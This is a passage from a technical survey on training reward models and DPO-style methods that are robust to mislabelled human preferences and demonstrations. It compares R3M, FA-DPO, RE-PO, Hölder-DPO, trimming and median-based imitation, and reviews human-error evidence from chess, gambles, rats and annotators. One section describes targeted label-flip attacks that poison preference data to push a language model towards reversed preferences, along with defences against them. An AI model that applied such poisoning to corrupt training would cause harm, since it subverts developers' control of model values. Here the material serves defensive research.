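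Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on this kind of error with three simulated robots. They generated preferences from the true reward, then reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest reward differences. The table shows the performance of the resulting policies as a fraction of what training on the true reward achieved.

| Robot and method | 6% of labels reversed | 12.5% reversed | 25% reversed |
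|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ordinary loss | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah, R3M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant, R3M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper, ordinary loss | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hopper, R3M | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine cases, but most of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Neither method worked well when a quarter of the clearest labels were wrong. Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the reward as accurately as if there were no wrong labels, but only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. If the share of wrong labels stays at 10% as the developer collects more, the error bound does not shrink to zero.

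R3M was also applied to human preferences about dialogue and summaries, with no errors added. An AI judge preferred the R3M model's answers to the starting model's 64% of the time for dialogue and 62% for summaries, compared with 60% and 58% for ordinary DPO. R3M gave a non-zero shift to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, and the judge agreed with the labels on those comparisons less often than with the other labels.

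These percentages depend on λ, so they do not estimate how many labels are wrong. With λ = 0.1, every comparison the model gives less than a 90% chance receives a shift, including many honest close calls. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with wrong labels only on clear-cut pairs, a method of this type flagged 35% of the correct comparisons, compared with 0.8% for their own method. The problem is not inevitable. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters (Long Version)* (2013) used shifts in ordinary classification, and when the labels contained no errors, almost all the shifts were zero and accuracy did not suffer.

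### Predicting which labels are wrong

A learner with a separate parameter for every comparison has very little evidence about each parameter. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts the probability of a flip from features of the comparison, so that what the learner finds out from one pair of long answers also applies to other such pairs. The method, FA-DPO, uses the Copas likelihood with a flip rate f that differs between comparisons. A logistic regression computes f from the two answers' lengths, their rewards, and how predictable the language model finds them, using the average and absolute difference of each measure across the two answers.

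The absolute difference in reward is the model's estimate of the value gap, so FA-DPO could in principle learn from the data whether errors become rarer as that gap grows, instead of assuming an answer. But Xu and colleagues did not test this. When they added artificial flips, they restricted their flip model to the length features.

In those tests, a randomly initialised logistic model scored each comparison, and Xu and colleagues reversed every label whose score was above a threshold. With 40% of labels reversed in a data set of helpful and harmless dialogues, DPO's accuracy on clean test comparisons fell from 98.9% to 58.6%, while FA-DPO's fell only from 99.6% to 98.8%. No method with a single flip rate came close to FA-DPO's accuracy. However, the flips followed a fixed rule based on features like those in the learner's model. Absent-minded errors may have no such pattern, in which case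 predicting a flip rate for each comparison would be little better than assuming a constant one.

A constant flip rate can also give each label its own reliability weight. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assign each annotator a reliability η, the probability that a label from that annotator is right. If the current model gives the recorded answer a probability of p, the probability that the label is right is

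w = ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p))

The method then trains the model on each label with weight w and on its reverse with weight 1 − w, and sets η to the average w of that annotator's labels. With η = 0.9, a label that contradicts the model by a gap of 10 gets a weight of 0.0004. With only one annotator, this procedure simply fits the Copas likelihood with a flip rate of 1 − η. A learner can therefore identify suspicious actions without assuming in advance that some are less reliable than others.

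### Reliability of whole demonstrators

When the learner knows who performed each action, it can estimate how reliable each person is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) gives each demonstrator a separate β and a separate bias added to the true reward. Its method, IRLEED, estimates these jointly with the shared reward, and demonstrators with a higher β influence the shared reward more. In grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators of mixed quality, IRLEED performed 30.3% better on average than maximum-entropy IRL.

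IRLEED suits a group in which some people are consistently careless or mistaken. It offers less protection against a single large mistake by a careful person, because that mistake lowers the β shared by all of the person's actions. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution. For example, the model can fit the data with a shared reward of zero and individual biases accounting for everything people do. They discourage this by penalising large biases, but do not prove that the method finds the true reward.

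### When the first estimate is wrong

All these methods judge an action by comparing it with the current reward estimate. If that estimate is badly wrong, they can mark correct actions as unreliable, which leaves little evidence for revising the estimate.

Suppose a driver turns down a scenic detour of 2 minutes on nine evenings, and on the tenth absent-mindedly takes one of 30 minutes. The learner infers how many minutes the view is worth, which cannot be negative. With Zheng and colleagues' model and b = 2, the best estimate is 0. But if the learner starts from an estimate of 40, the nine refusals look like errors with a gap of 38 and get reliabilities of about 0.02, while the one real mistake gets 0.77. EM then lowers the estimate to about 31 and stops. The total penalty is 38.5 there and 6.2 at zero, so the data are trillions of times less probable under this estimate than under the best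 one. Plain softmax's penalty has only one minimum in this example, so its answer would not depend on the starting value.

Statisticians have long known of this problem. Outliers "mask" one another when they distort the fit so much that none stands out, and they "swamp" good observations when the distorted fit makes these look wrong. In an example from She and Owen, ten of 75 observations are outliers. Penalising the size of the shifts, as R3M does, flagged four good observations and missed all ten outliers, and no value of the penalty fixed this. The four good observations had unusual inputs, which gave them a strong pull on the fitted line. By analogy, a reward learner might wrongly discard the few correct actions it has seen in an unusual and dangerous situation.

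To solve this, She and Owen change the penalty so that it penalizes large shifts no more than moderate ones. In the same example, this found exactly the ten outliers. But the fit can then have several local minima, as in the driver example, so they recommend starting from another robust estimate. Luo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for comparisons. Their starting estimate only has to get the direction of the reward right, although flips that depend on the features of the comparison can make even the direction wrong. A flip also cannot be reliably detected from a single label unless the gap is large.

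Cao and colleagues accept that a badly misaligned starting model could make their method treat wrong labels as correct. They reply that the language models they started from already had reasonable preferences, and that their experiments did not show this failure. A model that is merely uncertain does little harm, because if p is close to one half, every label gets a weight close to η, and training starts out as ordinary label smoothing. In experiments with injected noise, the estimated η stayed close to the true share of correct labels. This supports their reply for the overall error rate, but a learner could estimate that rate correctly and still misidentify which labels are wrong.

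The initial value of η also affected the results. With 0.9, a model trained by their method won 35.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers that corrects for length. With 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, it won about 31%. That was still better than ordinary DPO's 28.5%, but the improvement was less than half as large as with 0.9.

Xu and colleagues reduce the danger with a warm-up. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so the method first fits the flip model to the language model's early judgements, then updates the two models in turn. With 20% of labels reversed, accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it, even though the likelihood was the same. The warm-up relies on the early judgements being mostly right, and the proof that the flip model converges also assumes an accurate language model.

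For a small problem such as the driver's, the learner can run EM from several starting rewards and keep the result with the lowest penalty, but with a large language model each additional start requires another training run.

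## The view that no single demonstration should count for much

A learner that estimates the reliability of each action still assumes a model of how errors arise. Some of Zheng and colleagues' taxi drivers did not know the city and others padded the fare, and no single noise model describes both. Robust statistics can avoid this problem by using an estimator that a minority of the data cannot move far, whatever that minority contains, so the bad data does not need to be modeled.

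### Contamination and breakdown

Huber's contamination model, from 1964, describes data with a bad minority as

observed = (1 − ε) · P + ε · Z

P is the distribution the analyst wants to learn about, ε is the share of bad data, and Z can be any distribution. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses a harsher version for demonstrations, in which an adversary picks any share ε of the recorded actions, below one half, and replaces them with anything. Huber's bad data arrive at random, but this adversary could replace exactly the few trips that show how a driver treats a flooded road.

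The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to move the estimate any distance. Suppose an app records nine trips home as 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 minutes. The mean and median are both 10. If the app keeps recording after the last trip and logs 400 minutes instead of 12, the mean rises to 53 and the median stays at 10. One bad entry can move the mean any distance, so its breakdown point is practically zero in a large data set. The median stays within the range of the good values even if four of the nine entries are bad, and its breakdown point is one half. However, the median needs about 57% more data than the mean to reach the same precision when the data are clean and normally distributed.

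### A median over blocks of data

A turn onto the motorway is not a number, so a learner cannot take the median of a driver's turns. It can take the median of the penalties that those turns give to a candidate explanation. Liu and colleagues do this for behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's action probabilities without inferring a reward, but the same procedure could compare candidate rewards:

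1. Split the recorded actions at random into blocks of at most 1/(3ε) actions each.
2. In each block, compute the candidate's average penalty minus a rival's.
3. Take the median of these differences over all the blocks.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest median against its toughest rival.

The limit on block size keeps most blocks clean. Among N actions, at most εN are bad, and there are at least 3εN blocks, so at most a third of the blocks contain a bad action. The median therefore lies within the range of the clean blocks. The definition of the adversary allows any ε below one half, but the rule cannot work if ε is above one third, because each block would have to contain less than one action.

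The driver who took the ring road on nine evenings, then the river road, then the motorway, might take the ring road again on the twelfth evening. Under softmax, each ring-road trip favours "time" over "scenery" by 1.19 penalty points, while the river-road trip favours "scenery" by 1.81 and the motorway trip by 29.7. The average over all twelve trips favours "scenery" by 1.64. If the trips are split into six blocks of two, at least four blocks contain only ring-road trips, so the median of the block averages favours "time" by 1.19. This median would be the same if the motorway were 300 minutes slower instead of 30.

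Small blocks also hide ordinary errors. Another driver took the worse of two roads on 12% of evenings when the gap was 1, and fitting plain softmax to those choices gives a β of 1.99. In random blocks of five trips, about 53% contain no error, so the median block is error-free and the inferred β is infinite. In blocks of six, the median block contains one error, and the fitted β is 1.61. Larger blocks would reduce this bias, but protecting against 10% contamination limits blocks to three trips.

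Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's. With high probability, the squared distance between the learned and true action probabilities, averaged over the states that the expert visits, is at most of the order of

log(number of candidates / δ) / N + τ

Here δ sets the confidence level. The first term is the error that behaviour cloning would have with clean data, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term, τ, is the final value of the median objective. It contains a part proportional to ε, which more data do not remove, and a part due to imperfect optimisation.

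Some error of this kind is unavoidable. If an adversary can replace 5% of the trips, a driver who never goes by the river and one who goes that way on 5% of evenings can produce identical records. The bound on lost reward is even weaker, because it takes the square root of the expression above and divides it by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, this division multiplies the square root by 10,000.

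The 2022 experiments were much more encouraging than these bounds. Liu and colleagues recorded trained expert agents controlling four simulated robots and corrupted up to 20% of the actions, by pushing them to the limits of their range or drawing them at random. With 60,000 recorded actions, the median method earned nearly as much reward as ordinary behaviour cloning on clean data. Ordinary cloning did very badly on the corrupted data, even when the sample was increased from 5,000 to 80,000 actions. The median method also beat a method that weights each action by its probability under the previous estimate and so can reinforce an early mistake. But the experts were competent programs, so these experiments hardly test the bias that small blocks create when people misjudge close choices.

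### Letting go of improbable labels

Hölder-DPO, from Fujisawa and colleagues, keeps every comparison in the objective and changes the loss instead. Ordinary DPO minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a recorded label. Up to a constant, this average is the KL divergence from the observed labels to the model's predictions. Ordinary DPO is sensitive to contamination because the penalty for a single label has no upper limit, so the model has to give some probability to every label, however wrong.

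Fujisawa and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a member of the Hölder family of divergences. In the form that they train, each comparison contributes

loss = −(1 + γ) · p^γ + γ · p^(1+γ)

The power γ is positive and unrelated to the discount factor. This loss rises from −1 when p is 1 to 0 when p is 0, so the loss for the worst label is only 1 higher than for a perfect one.

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that under Hölder-DPO, the influence of a flipped label contains an extra factor of p^γ. A label pulls on the gap with force 1 − p under DPO and p^γ · (1 − p) under Hölder-DPO, so the Hölder-DPO force returns to zero as the label becomes less probable. The next table compares the two forces for γ = 2, the value used in most of the experiments.

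| How far the label contradicts the model | DPO (bounded) | Hölder-DPO (redescending) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.000000002 |

Bounded influence limits the effect of each label but not the combined effect of many. A hundred flipped labels with a gap of 10 have as much influence under DPO as two hundred labels with a gap of 0. Under Hölder-DPO, the same hundred together have far less influence than a single label with a gap of 0. This protection extends to a shared β. Momozaki and Nakagawa show that no ordinary noise distribution makes influence on slopes redescend, but their result applies only to maximum likelihood, which Hölder-DPO does not use.

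Fujisawa and colleagues also prove that under DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO, the influence of an extreme label is bounded but does not fall back to zero. The influence is unbounded under IPO, a variant of DPO that penalises the squared distance between the model's score and a fixed target. Fujisawa and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Dr. DPO as about plain DPO, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula they give. Dr. DPO, a 2024 method, minimises −β′ times the logarithm of the average of p^(1/β′), where β′ is a tuning constant. Differentiating this shows that the force from each label is proportional to p^(1/β′) · (1 − p). If the rest of the data keep the average away from zero, that force vanishes for an extreme label, as it does under Hölder-DPO.

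With γ = 2, the loss that Fujisawa and colleagues use for a label and the loss for its reverse add up to −1. If a random share f of the labels is flipped, the expected loss is therefore (1 − 2f) times the clean loss, minus f, and the best reward is the same for every f below one half. This means that, unlike robust DPO, the method does not need to know the flip rate. But it also treats honest misjudgements as flips. For the driver who took the worse road on 12% of evenings, the loss keeps falling as β grows, so the fitted β is infinite and the learner can find the direction of the reward but not its scale.

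The cause is an approximation in the trained loss, which includes p^(1+γ) only for the recorded label, while the exact divergence sums it over both possible labels. With the exact divergence, the fitted β would be 1.99 both before and after a disastrous error with a gap of 10. Fujisawa and colleagues call their approximation coarse and leave a better one to future work.

### Finding the wrong labels

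If flipped labels contribute almost nothing to the objective, the remaining data look like a clean distribution scaled by 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction of flipped labels. Hölder-DPO therefore fits a scaling factor along with the model and estimates ε as 1 minus that factor. It then flags that fraction of the comparisons, choosing those with the lowest probability under the trained model. The method needs no clean validation data.

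Fujisawa and colleagues first tested this on film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, wrote continuations of review openings, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, kept 10,000 for training, and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% but then levelled off. When the true rate was 40%, the results depended on γ:

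| γ | Estimated flip rate | Share of flagged labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% |

At γ = 2, the method flagged few correct labels but found only about 55% of the flips. At γ = 6, it found about 86%. A developer who does not know the true flip rate has no obvious way to choose between these settings.

Detection of flipped labels was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a set of 42,500 dialogues in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. This test was probably easier, because a strong model's answer is often clearly better than the alternative, so a flipped label stands out. The gains were smaller on a multilingual dialogue set with 40% of labels flipped. GPT-4 preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's answer to the reference answer 63% of the time when the model was trained with Hölder-DPO, compared with 58%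 for DPO and 61% for Dr. DPO.

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to the original Anthropic HH dataset, a widely used set of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, without adding any flips. The method estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, in line with earlier reports. This estimate deserves some caution, because at the same γ the method had estimated 24% on the film reviews when the true figure was 40%. When they read the flagged examples, they often found requests that a model should refuse, but both answers gave the information. Choosing between two bad answers is different from an absent-minded slip like the driver's turn onto the motorway.

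Removing the flagged comparisons improved every training method tested. Plain DPO on the cleaned data outperformed Hölder-DPO on the original data. The redescending loss may therefore be more useful for finding suspect labels than for training the final model.

### Flips that someone chooses

Randomly flipped labels push the reward in many directions and partly cancel out, but an adversary can choose flips that all push the same way. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. For these rewards, flipping a label changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. The learner can compute the size of this change before training, whether or not the label is wrong.

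Their defence removes the K comparisons in which a flip could do the most damage. It does not try to work out which labels are wrong, so a bad initial estimate of the reward cannot mislead it. If an adversary flips at most K labels, the surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most

K · s / (N − K)

where s is the largest possible change among the comparisons that remain. The full bound adds the error from throwing away good data.

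Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit answers, with 30% of the labels flipped in one of three ways. The random flips ignored the content, and the "largest" flips reversed the comparisons with the greatest feature differences. For the targeted flips, a greedy search picked labels that together pushed the model towards roughly the opposite of its proper preferences. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained by DPO on clean labels, measured by KL divergence over 100 candidate answers. The penalty in two of the rows discourages moving far from the starting model.

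| Method | Random flips | Largest flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO, given the 30% flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO is the best method against random label flips but the worst when an adversary chooses which labels to flip. At a flip rate of 30%, its correction multiplies the influence of an extreme label by 1.75, which strengthens the adversary's attack.

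Dr. DPO fails for a different reason. It gives more weight to labels that the model already rates as probable, so once the model has begun to fit the adversary's labels, the honest labels get less weight. Hölder-DPO uses a similar weighting and could fail in the same way, but Yang and colleagues did not test it.

Trimming worked very well against the largest flips because it removed exactly the labels that the adversary had changed. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the changed labels and did slightly worse than no defence. The penalty helped much more against that attack, and adding trimming gave a small further improvement.

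Absent-minded drivers do not coordinate their mistakes, so the targeted attack is a poor model of them. It better describes taxi drivers who all take longer routes to pad their fares. The largest flips matter even without an adversary, because options with very different features often have very different values. A demonstrator whose mistakes happened to fall on such choices could mislead robust DPO more than plain DPO, as in the middle column.

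### What the protection costs

Trimming also discards good data. When Yang and colleagues trained on clean labels but still removed 30% of the comparisons, the model was 0.018 from the clean one, the same distance as after the attack on the largest differences. In smaller experiments on three datasets, where a targeted attack flipped only 5% of the labels, trimming with the penalty left the model two to three times as far from the clean one as plain DPO did. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) reports a similar pattern for another robust variant of DPO, which did slightly worse than the baseline when noise was low and better when it was high. Since disastrous mistakes are usually much rarer than 5%, a defence against them is worthwhile only if it does very little harm on clean data.

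Like reliability weights, a redescending loss can have several local optima. In the earlier example, a driver turned down a 2-minute scenic detour nine times and absent-mindedly accepted a 30-minute one. With γ = 2, a Hölder learner that starts from a low value for the view correctly settles near zero. If it starts above about 17 minutes, it assigns the nine refusals such low probability that the one mistake influences the estimate more than all of them together, and the estimate moves upwards if it moves at all. Liu and colleagues' median objective has a related problem because they have only a heuristic for minimising it. But their guarantee depends on the value the heuristic actually reaches, so a low final value is evidence that the search succeeded.

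The theory behind Hölder-DPO requires the average of p^γ over the flipped labels to be close to zero, where p is a label's probability under the true reward. Disastrous mistakes meet this condition almost by definition, because they are very improbable under that reward. With γ = 2, p^γ is about 2 in a billion for a flip with a reward gap of 10, but 0.14 for a flip with a gap of 0.5. The method also treats the majority's judgement as the truth, which Fujisawa and colleagues consider reasonable for removing toxic answers but not for questions on which minority opinions should count.

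Wrong labels on close calls are hard to find whatever loss is used. Luo and colleagues calculate that, if flipped and correct labels were equally common, even a learner that knew the true reward would be wrong about whether a label was flipped 27% of the time at a gap of 1 and 0.7% of the time at a gap of 5. A gap slightly above log n is enough to identify every flip among n comparisons. For a dataset of 20,000 comparisons, log n is about 10.

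## Do people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones?

Under softmax, the error rate keeps falling as the gap in value between the options grows, while under epsilon-random choice, alone or mixed with softmax, it levels off at a floor. The predictions differ most at large gaps, so the best test is choices in which one option is far worse than the other.

Ruling out a flat tail takes many such choices. If nobody errs in 300 of them, an error rate above 1% is unlikely, but excluding a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Researchers also need a measure of how bad each error is that doesn't come from the choices themselves. If they fitted the Bradley–Terry model to annotators' answers and plotted disagreement against the fitted gap, disagreement would fall as the gap grew, whatever the annotators were like. This is because the model assigns large gaps to the pairs on which annotators agree.

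A reward gap can also be large because one option is obviously worse, such as a 40-minute road compared with a 10-minute one, or because the stakes are high even though the options are hard to tell apart. If the gaps are equal, softmax predicts the same error rate in both cases, but people's error rates may differ.

### Preferring to hit a sheep

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* set the gains and losses in advance. Online workers compared clips of a delivery van moving three steps on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50 and ended the trip, and an ordinary move usually cost $1 or $2. The workers learned these amounts and drove the van before judging clips. However, everyone received a flat $5, so wrong answers did not reduce their pay.

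The researchers dropped the data from 58 of the 143 workers because they scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a comprehension survey. They then dropped 35 of the remaining 85 (41%) because each had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not.

To turn this into an error rate per comparison, suppose each worker compared a crash with no crash m times and erred each time with probability q. The share of workers who never err is then (1 − q)^m, which should equal 50/85. Each worker judged 40 to 50 pairs, but only some involved a sheep, so m is uncertain.

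It is also unclear how many of the 85 people could have made this mistake. In the first of two rounds of data collection, the researchers paired a clip that ended the trip only with another that ended it in the same place, so a crash never appeared next to a safe clip. The second round supplied about a fifth of the comparisons that survived the filtering, which corresponds to about 10 of the 50 remaining people. If all 35 who preferred a crash took part in the second round, they were 35 of about 45 people who could have made the mistake.

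| Crash comparisons per person | Error rate if all 85 people faced them | Error rate if only about 45 did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 14% |
| 25 | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 3.0% |

Even the lowest of these rates is far higher than softmax predicts. The researchers fitted a logistic model to the 50 remaining people, with a weight of 0.34 on each dollar collected during a clip and 0.32 on each dollar the van could still earn afterwards. If a crash loses $50 and gives up a position worth $40, the model predicts that someone will prefer it with a probability of about 1 in 9 trillion. Dividing both weights by 6.5 would raise this to 1%, but the model would then predict errors on 43% of choices where the clips differ by $5 in reward, up from 15%.

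Some of the dropped workers may have clicked at random throughout, and others may have misunderstood the sheep, so the filtering does not show that attentive people occasionally slip. The comprehension survey offered "You are rewarded for collecting a sheep" as a wrong answer, and someone who got that question completely wrong could still pass. The number of crashes each dropped person preferred would help separate these explanations. If everyone had an independent 5% chance of slipping on each of ten crash comparisons, about 27 of the 35 would have preferred a crash exactly once. People who thought sheep were valuable would have preferred crashes nearly every time.

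The researchers also tested whether adding a constant probability of random answers, fitted to the data, helped to predict the choices, and found that it did not. In a softmax model where people judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible driving, the average penalty per comparison on held-out data was 0.573 with and without the random answers. In a model where people add up the rewards within the clip, it was 0.620 in both cases. Any improvement hidden by rounding is less than 2 points of log-likelihood over all 1,812 comparisons. Switching from summed rewards to regret gained about 85 points, so the definition of value mattered much more than the extra noise.

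This result is fair for the 50 people who remained, but it is weak evidence against random answers in general, because the researchers had already removed everyone who made the most revealing kind of error. With the logistic weights above, a single preference for a crash would have added about 30 points to the softmax penalty, compared with about 5 to the penalty for a mixture with ε = 0.02. The remaining comparisons were also hard to predict. A penalty of 0.573 is equivalent to giving each recorded answer a probability of 56%, and when two options are close in value, a few random answers have much the same effect as a slightly lower β.

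### Trembles in choices between gambles

Economists have looked for random choices, or trembles, in experiments where people pick one of two gambles. Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the Presence of a Tremble in Economic Experiments*, use the three classical tests of a statistical restriction to check whether ε is zero.

One of these, the Lagrange multiplier test, starts from the model without trembles and asks whether the fit would improve if ε rose slightly above zero. If that model gives an observed choice a probability of p, the mixture gives it (1 − ε)p + ε/2. At ε = 0, the logarithm of this probability changes at the rate

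1/(2p) − 1

An error with a probability of 1 in 1,000 contributes +499, while a correct choice between the same options contributes about −0.5. So 999 correct choices cancel one error, which is the ratio the model without trembles predicts. A few more large errors than expected can determine the test's result. But Cauchy noise or a mixture of careful and careless people would also produce extra large errors, so a positive result does not show that the error rate is constant.

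Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, compared trembles with two other explanations of inconsistent choices. One is white noise added to the difference in value, as in the probit model. The other is random preference, in which people's taste for risk varies from one choice to the next. The data came from two samples of 46 people, who each made 90 choices between pairs of gambles. The best model combined random preference with a tremble, and trembles became less frequent as people gained experience.

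This supports a floor under the error rate, but less directly than it may seem. Without a tremble, a random-preference model gives zero probability to choosing a gamble that is worse in every respect, since no ordinary attitude to risk would favour it. Softmax and probit already allow such errors through value noise, so adding a tremble might improve them much less than it improves a random-preference model. The decline in trembles with experience also counts against a fixed ε, and suggests that some trembles came from people who were not yet used to the task.

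### Blunders in solved chess positions

Chess provides much more data on people who know the rules and want to win. Computers have solved every position with at most six pieces, so we know whether each move leads to a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these results to check human moves in 24.6 million positions from amateur games online and 880,000 from international tournaments. They call a move a blunder if it worsens the outcome under perfect play.

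They count turning a win into a draw and turning a win into a loss as the same kind of error, so their results do not show how the blunder rate varies with cost. They do show how it varies with the share of legal moves that are blunders. If b of the n legal moves are blunders, they approximate the blunder rate by

P(blunder) = b / (c(n − b) + b)

Here each sound move is c times as likely as each blunder. The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. If all blunders are equally bad, this is the softmax model with βΔ = log c, so βΔ is about 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the tournament players.

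A pure epsilon-random player would blunder in direct proportion to the share of possible moves that are blunders. The next table compares each fitted curve with an epsilon-random player whose ε is set so that the two blunder rates match where 90% of possible moves are blunders.

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs, fitted | Amateurs, epsilon-random | Tournament players, fitted | Tournament players, epsilon-random |
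|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

When few of the available moves are blunders, real players avoid them much better than the epsilon-random model predicts. The fitted curves also limit how often players can pick a move at random. Where 10% of moves are blunders, a random pick is a blunder one time in ten, so a blunder rate of 0.7% allows an ε of at most about 7%. For tournament players the limit is about 1%. These limits apply only to picks that are uniform over all legal moves, and they rely on curves that fit the data approximately. Tournament games have higher stakes than casual ones, but the players are also much stronger, so we can't tell how much the stakes contributed to the lower limit.

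Differences in skill also look more like differences in β than in ε. When Anderson and colleagues plotted blunder rates against players' ratings on a logarithmic scale, the curves for safer and more dangerous positions were almost parallel, so a given increase in rating reduced the blunder rate by a similar proportion in each. Lowering c from 20 to 10 multiplies the blunder rate by 2.0 where 30% of the available moves are blunders and by 1.5 where 90% are. Making 10% of players' moves random instead would multiply it by 2.3 and 1.2, and the curves would be further from parallel.

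Blunders were also more common on moves that players had spent longer considering, even among players facing the same position. We would expect the opposite if most blunders were absent-minded. A player who thinks for a long time and then blunders has probably misjudged a hard position. In the three-minute games, the blunder rate was fairly flat until about ten seconds remained on the clock, then rose sharply.

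However, one β per player is not enough. In some common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, even though a blunder could only turn a win into a draw. Blunders also depend on the opponent's possible replies, because a bad move is harder to recognise if most replies fail to punish it. Equally costly mistakes can therefore have very different probabilities, and a costly mistake can be common if it is hard to recognise.

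The same positions would allow a more direct test. From a winning position, some mistakes lead to a draw, which gives up half a point, and others lead to a defeat, which gives up a full point. If players make the second kind less often when both are equally hard to spot, the size of a mistake itself affects how often players make it. If they make both kinds equally often, the difficulty of the position explains most of the apparent sensitivity to a mistake's size.

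### Lapses that depend on the reward

Observers in vision experiments sometimes fail even when the stimulus is very strong, as did the one who blinked in Wichmann and Hill's example. This seemed to be the best evidence for errors at a constant rate, but a stronger stimulus makes the observer surer of the answer without increasing the value gap, because the reward for being right stays the same.

Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, built this into a softmax model. If a correct answer earns r and a wrong one earns nothing, the value gap approaches r as the stimulus becomes obvious, and the error rate levels off at

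1 / (1 + exp(βr))

On one account, observers sometimes try the action that seems worse in case they have underestimated its reward. This exploration follows softmax, but the resulting errors look like a constant lapse rate when plotted against stimulus strength.

They tested the idea on 17 rats over 347,537 trials. The rats heard clicks, saw flashes or got both, and earned a drop of water for correctly reporting whether the rate was above or below 12.5 per second. The error rates on the easiest fast and slow stimuli added up to 6% with both, 17% with flashes alone and 21% with clicks alone. If motor slips at a fixed rate had caused these errors, the total would have been the same in all three conditions.

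Inattention could still explain the difference if the rats paid more attention to two signals than to one. Pisupati and colleagues therefore added trials with both signals in which the flashes always came at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to be useful. These trials were just as noticeable as the other two-signal trials, and a rat could not tell them apart without paying attention, so inattention predicts the same lapse rate on both. The rats lapsed more on the added trials, as the exploration model predicts when the values are more uncertain. When the experimenters changed the size or probability of the reward for one response, only the lapses associated with that response changed.

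*Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* reports a related pattern in two monkeys, whose lapse rates rose with a measure of how strongly each reward affected their next choice (r = 0.49 over 89 sessions). If lapses came from fatigue or loss of interest, the monkeys should have learned least in the sessions with the most lapses. Fatigue is therefore a poor explanation for most of these lapses, though a correlation of this size leaves room for other causes.

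The rat experiments are good evidence that some apparently random errors depend on what is at stake. They are less informative about disasters, because a rat that chose wrongly lost only a drop of water and could learn something from the guess. With flashes alone, the average error rate on the easiest trials was about 8.5%, which corresponds to βr = 2.4. If β stayed the same and the reward were four times as large, softmax would give about one error in 13,000 trials. An animal that explores less when more is at stake might come close to that rate, but one that occasionally bumps the wrong port would not.

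### Annotators

Published error rates for people who compare outputs to train AI systems are often averages for each person. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, cite a study of preference feedback in which people's error rates ranged from 12% to 37%. To simulate annotators like these, they gave each one a β between 0.1 and 10 and an accidental error rate between 0 and 20%, both drawn at random.

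We can't tell from an average error rate whether annotators make large mistakes less often than small ones. An average of 12% fits a softmax annotator with a βΔ of 2.0 on every pair, but it also fits an epsilon-random annotator with ε = 0.24. On a pair with five times the usual reward gap, the softmax annotator would err about once in 21,000 times, while the epsilon-random annotator would still err 12% of the time.

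The sheep comparisons are consistent with the 5% error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed for obvious pairs, but the range they allow is too wide to confirm it. Large differences between outputs are easier to see, but annotators who are paid the same whatever they answer have little reason to be more careful with them, since they lose no more by missing a large difference than a small one.

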